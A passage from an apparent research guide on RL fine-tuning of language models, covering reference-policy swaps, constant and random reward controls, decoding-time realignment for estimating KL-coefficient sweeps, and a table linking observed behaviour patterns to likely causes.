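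The behaviour must remain common enough to appear in samples, perhaps at 5%. In the film-line experiments by Clay and colleagues, models trained not to produce the line never learned it, even though the reward favoured it. Supervised training that makes the behaviour rarer could also change other habits, so a comparison model should receive the same amount of training on similar examples that still contain the behaviour.

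### Swapping the reference policy

The model with the rare behaviour can also be used as a reference policy. Combining two starting models with two reference policies gives four runs at the same β. If the behaviour's final share depends on the reference, the penalty controls it. If it depends on the starting model, training either hasn't finished or has little effect on the behaviour.

Raising β strengthens the pull towards the reference policy on every behaviour at once, so a habit may survive because the policy learned less overall. Swapping the reference while holding β fixed avoids this error, because it changes which version of the habit the penalty supports. The two references should otherwise be as similar as possible, since a reference from a different model family would change many other habits too.

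Swapping only the reference policy doesn't remove preferences that a reward model learned from the original model's outputs. Removing them requires the crossed design with two reward models.

### Constant and random rewards

A control run with a constant reward shows what the rest of the training objective does. In GRPO, a constant reward makes every advantage zero, so only terms such as the penalty or an entropy bonus can move the policy. If the penalty is the only such term and the run starts at the reference policy, the model shouldn't change. If the run starts from a different policy, it shows how the penalty alone moves the model toward the reference.

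A random reward contains no information about the responses but still produces updates, so a run with one can show that some changes under the real reward are not responses to what that reward measures. But a random reward isn't neutral. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao et al., 2025) reported that training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with one led to large gains on the mathematics benchmark MATH-500.

*Checking the Checkers* reports that the gains mostly vanished on the 2025 AIME problems, and that Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse. Qwen2.5-Math-7B also appears to have memorised part of MATH-500. Given the first 60% of each problem, it could complete 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that uninformative rewards make Qwen models retrieve memorised answers instead of reasoning.

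Memorisation may not be the whole explanation. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) uses training problems that its researchers believe Qwen hadn't seen, and argues that clipped updates under random rewards mainly change the policy's entropy. If so, these updates could raise or lower any measure of variety without favouring any particular answer.

The prompt can also affect the result. In *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), researchers trained an OLMo-2 checkpoint with coin-toss rewards on strings of random tokens. When the strings came with an instruction to solve a mathematics problem, accuracy on real test problems rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%, but the outcome was very different without the instruction. Random updates can evidently strengthen behaviours that the prompt brings out, even when the prompt contains no problem to solve.

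A random-reward run is best used to measure how much a behaviour changes when the reward carries no information. It should use the same prompts, clipping and group size as the real run, with several seeds. The random rewards should also be positive as often as the real ones, because this affects the rewards' standard deviation σ and so the effective KL coefficient. If a behaviour changes as much under random rewards as under the real reward, the change is not evidence that the real reward favours or disfavours it.

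### Approximating a sweep without retraining

A full set of controls can require dozens of runs. *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models* (2024) describes a way to estimate the results at other coefficients from a single trained model. If a policy is optimal for β, dividing its probabilities by the reference policy's gives a number proportional to exp(r/β). Raising that number to the power λ gives exp(λr/β), which is the factor for a coefficient of β/λ. The new policy is therefore

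π_(β/λ)(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(1 − λ) · π_β(y)^λ.

Setting λ to 0 gives the reference policy, and setting it to 1 gives the trained one. Values above 1 correspond to a weaker penalty than the one used in training. If the phrase has a 90% share in the reference policy and 77% after training at β = 0.1, the formula gives, without further training, 85% for β = 0.2 and 55% for β = 0.05.

The formula is exact for whole responses, but normalizing the probabilities would require summing over every possible response, which is infeasible. A practical approximation combines the two models' next-token probabilities, but it ignores how each token affects the rest of the response and requires running both models to generate text.

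A more serious limitation for diagnosis is that the formula attributes every difference between the two models to the reward. Suppose prose solutions earn the same reward as code, but chance drift has reduced their share from 30% to 10%. Setting λ to 2 gives 2.8%, as if prose earned less reward. The method helps choose which coefficients deserve real runs, but it can't distinguish the reward's effect from that of imperfect training. It also can't reproduce a run at β = 0, where the formula for the optimal policy doesn't apply.

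### Matching patterns to explanations

Each pattern below supports one explanation more than the others, but leaves at least one rival.

| Observed pattern | Supported explanation | Main remaining rival |
|---|---|---|
| Less common as β falls, even at equal realised KL | Anchored by the penalty | The penalty slows random drift, and the reward is indifferent |
| Less common as β falls at equal steps, but not at equal realised KL | Higher β reduced training overall | Too few seeds to detect a specific effect |
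| More common as β falls | Favoured by the reward | Drift towards initially common answers, or a preference that the reward model inherited from the reference policy |
| Equally common at every β, including a long run at zero, while other behaviours change | Left alone | Opposite effects on different prompts cancel out |
| Neither the behaviour nor realised KL changes with β | None, because the sweep didn't vary the pull | The estimator has no useful gradient, or every coefficient is too small |
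| More common at first, then less common as β falls | The reward gap changes sign | Instability at low β |
| Returns at β = 0 after removal | Favoured by the reward | Updates to related behaviours bring it back |
| Returns after removal only with the penalty on | The penalty can restore it | The reward may oppose it or be indifferent |
| Final share depends on which reference policy the run uses | The penalty controls it | The references differ in other ways |
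| Changes equally under real and random rewards | Training dynamics | The real reward has a small effect that noise hides |
| Disappears in an unpenalised run that collapses | None | The reward may disfavour it, which a stable run could show |
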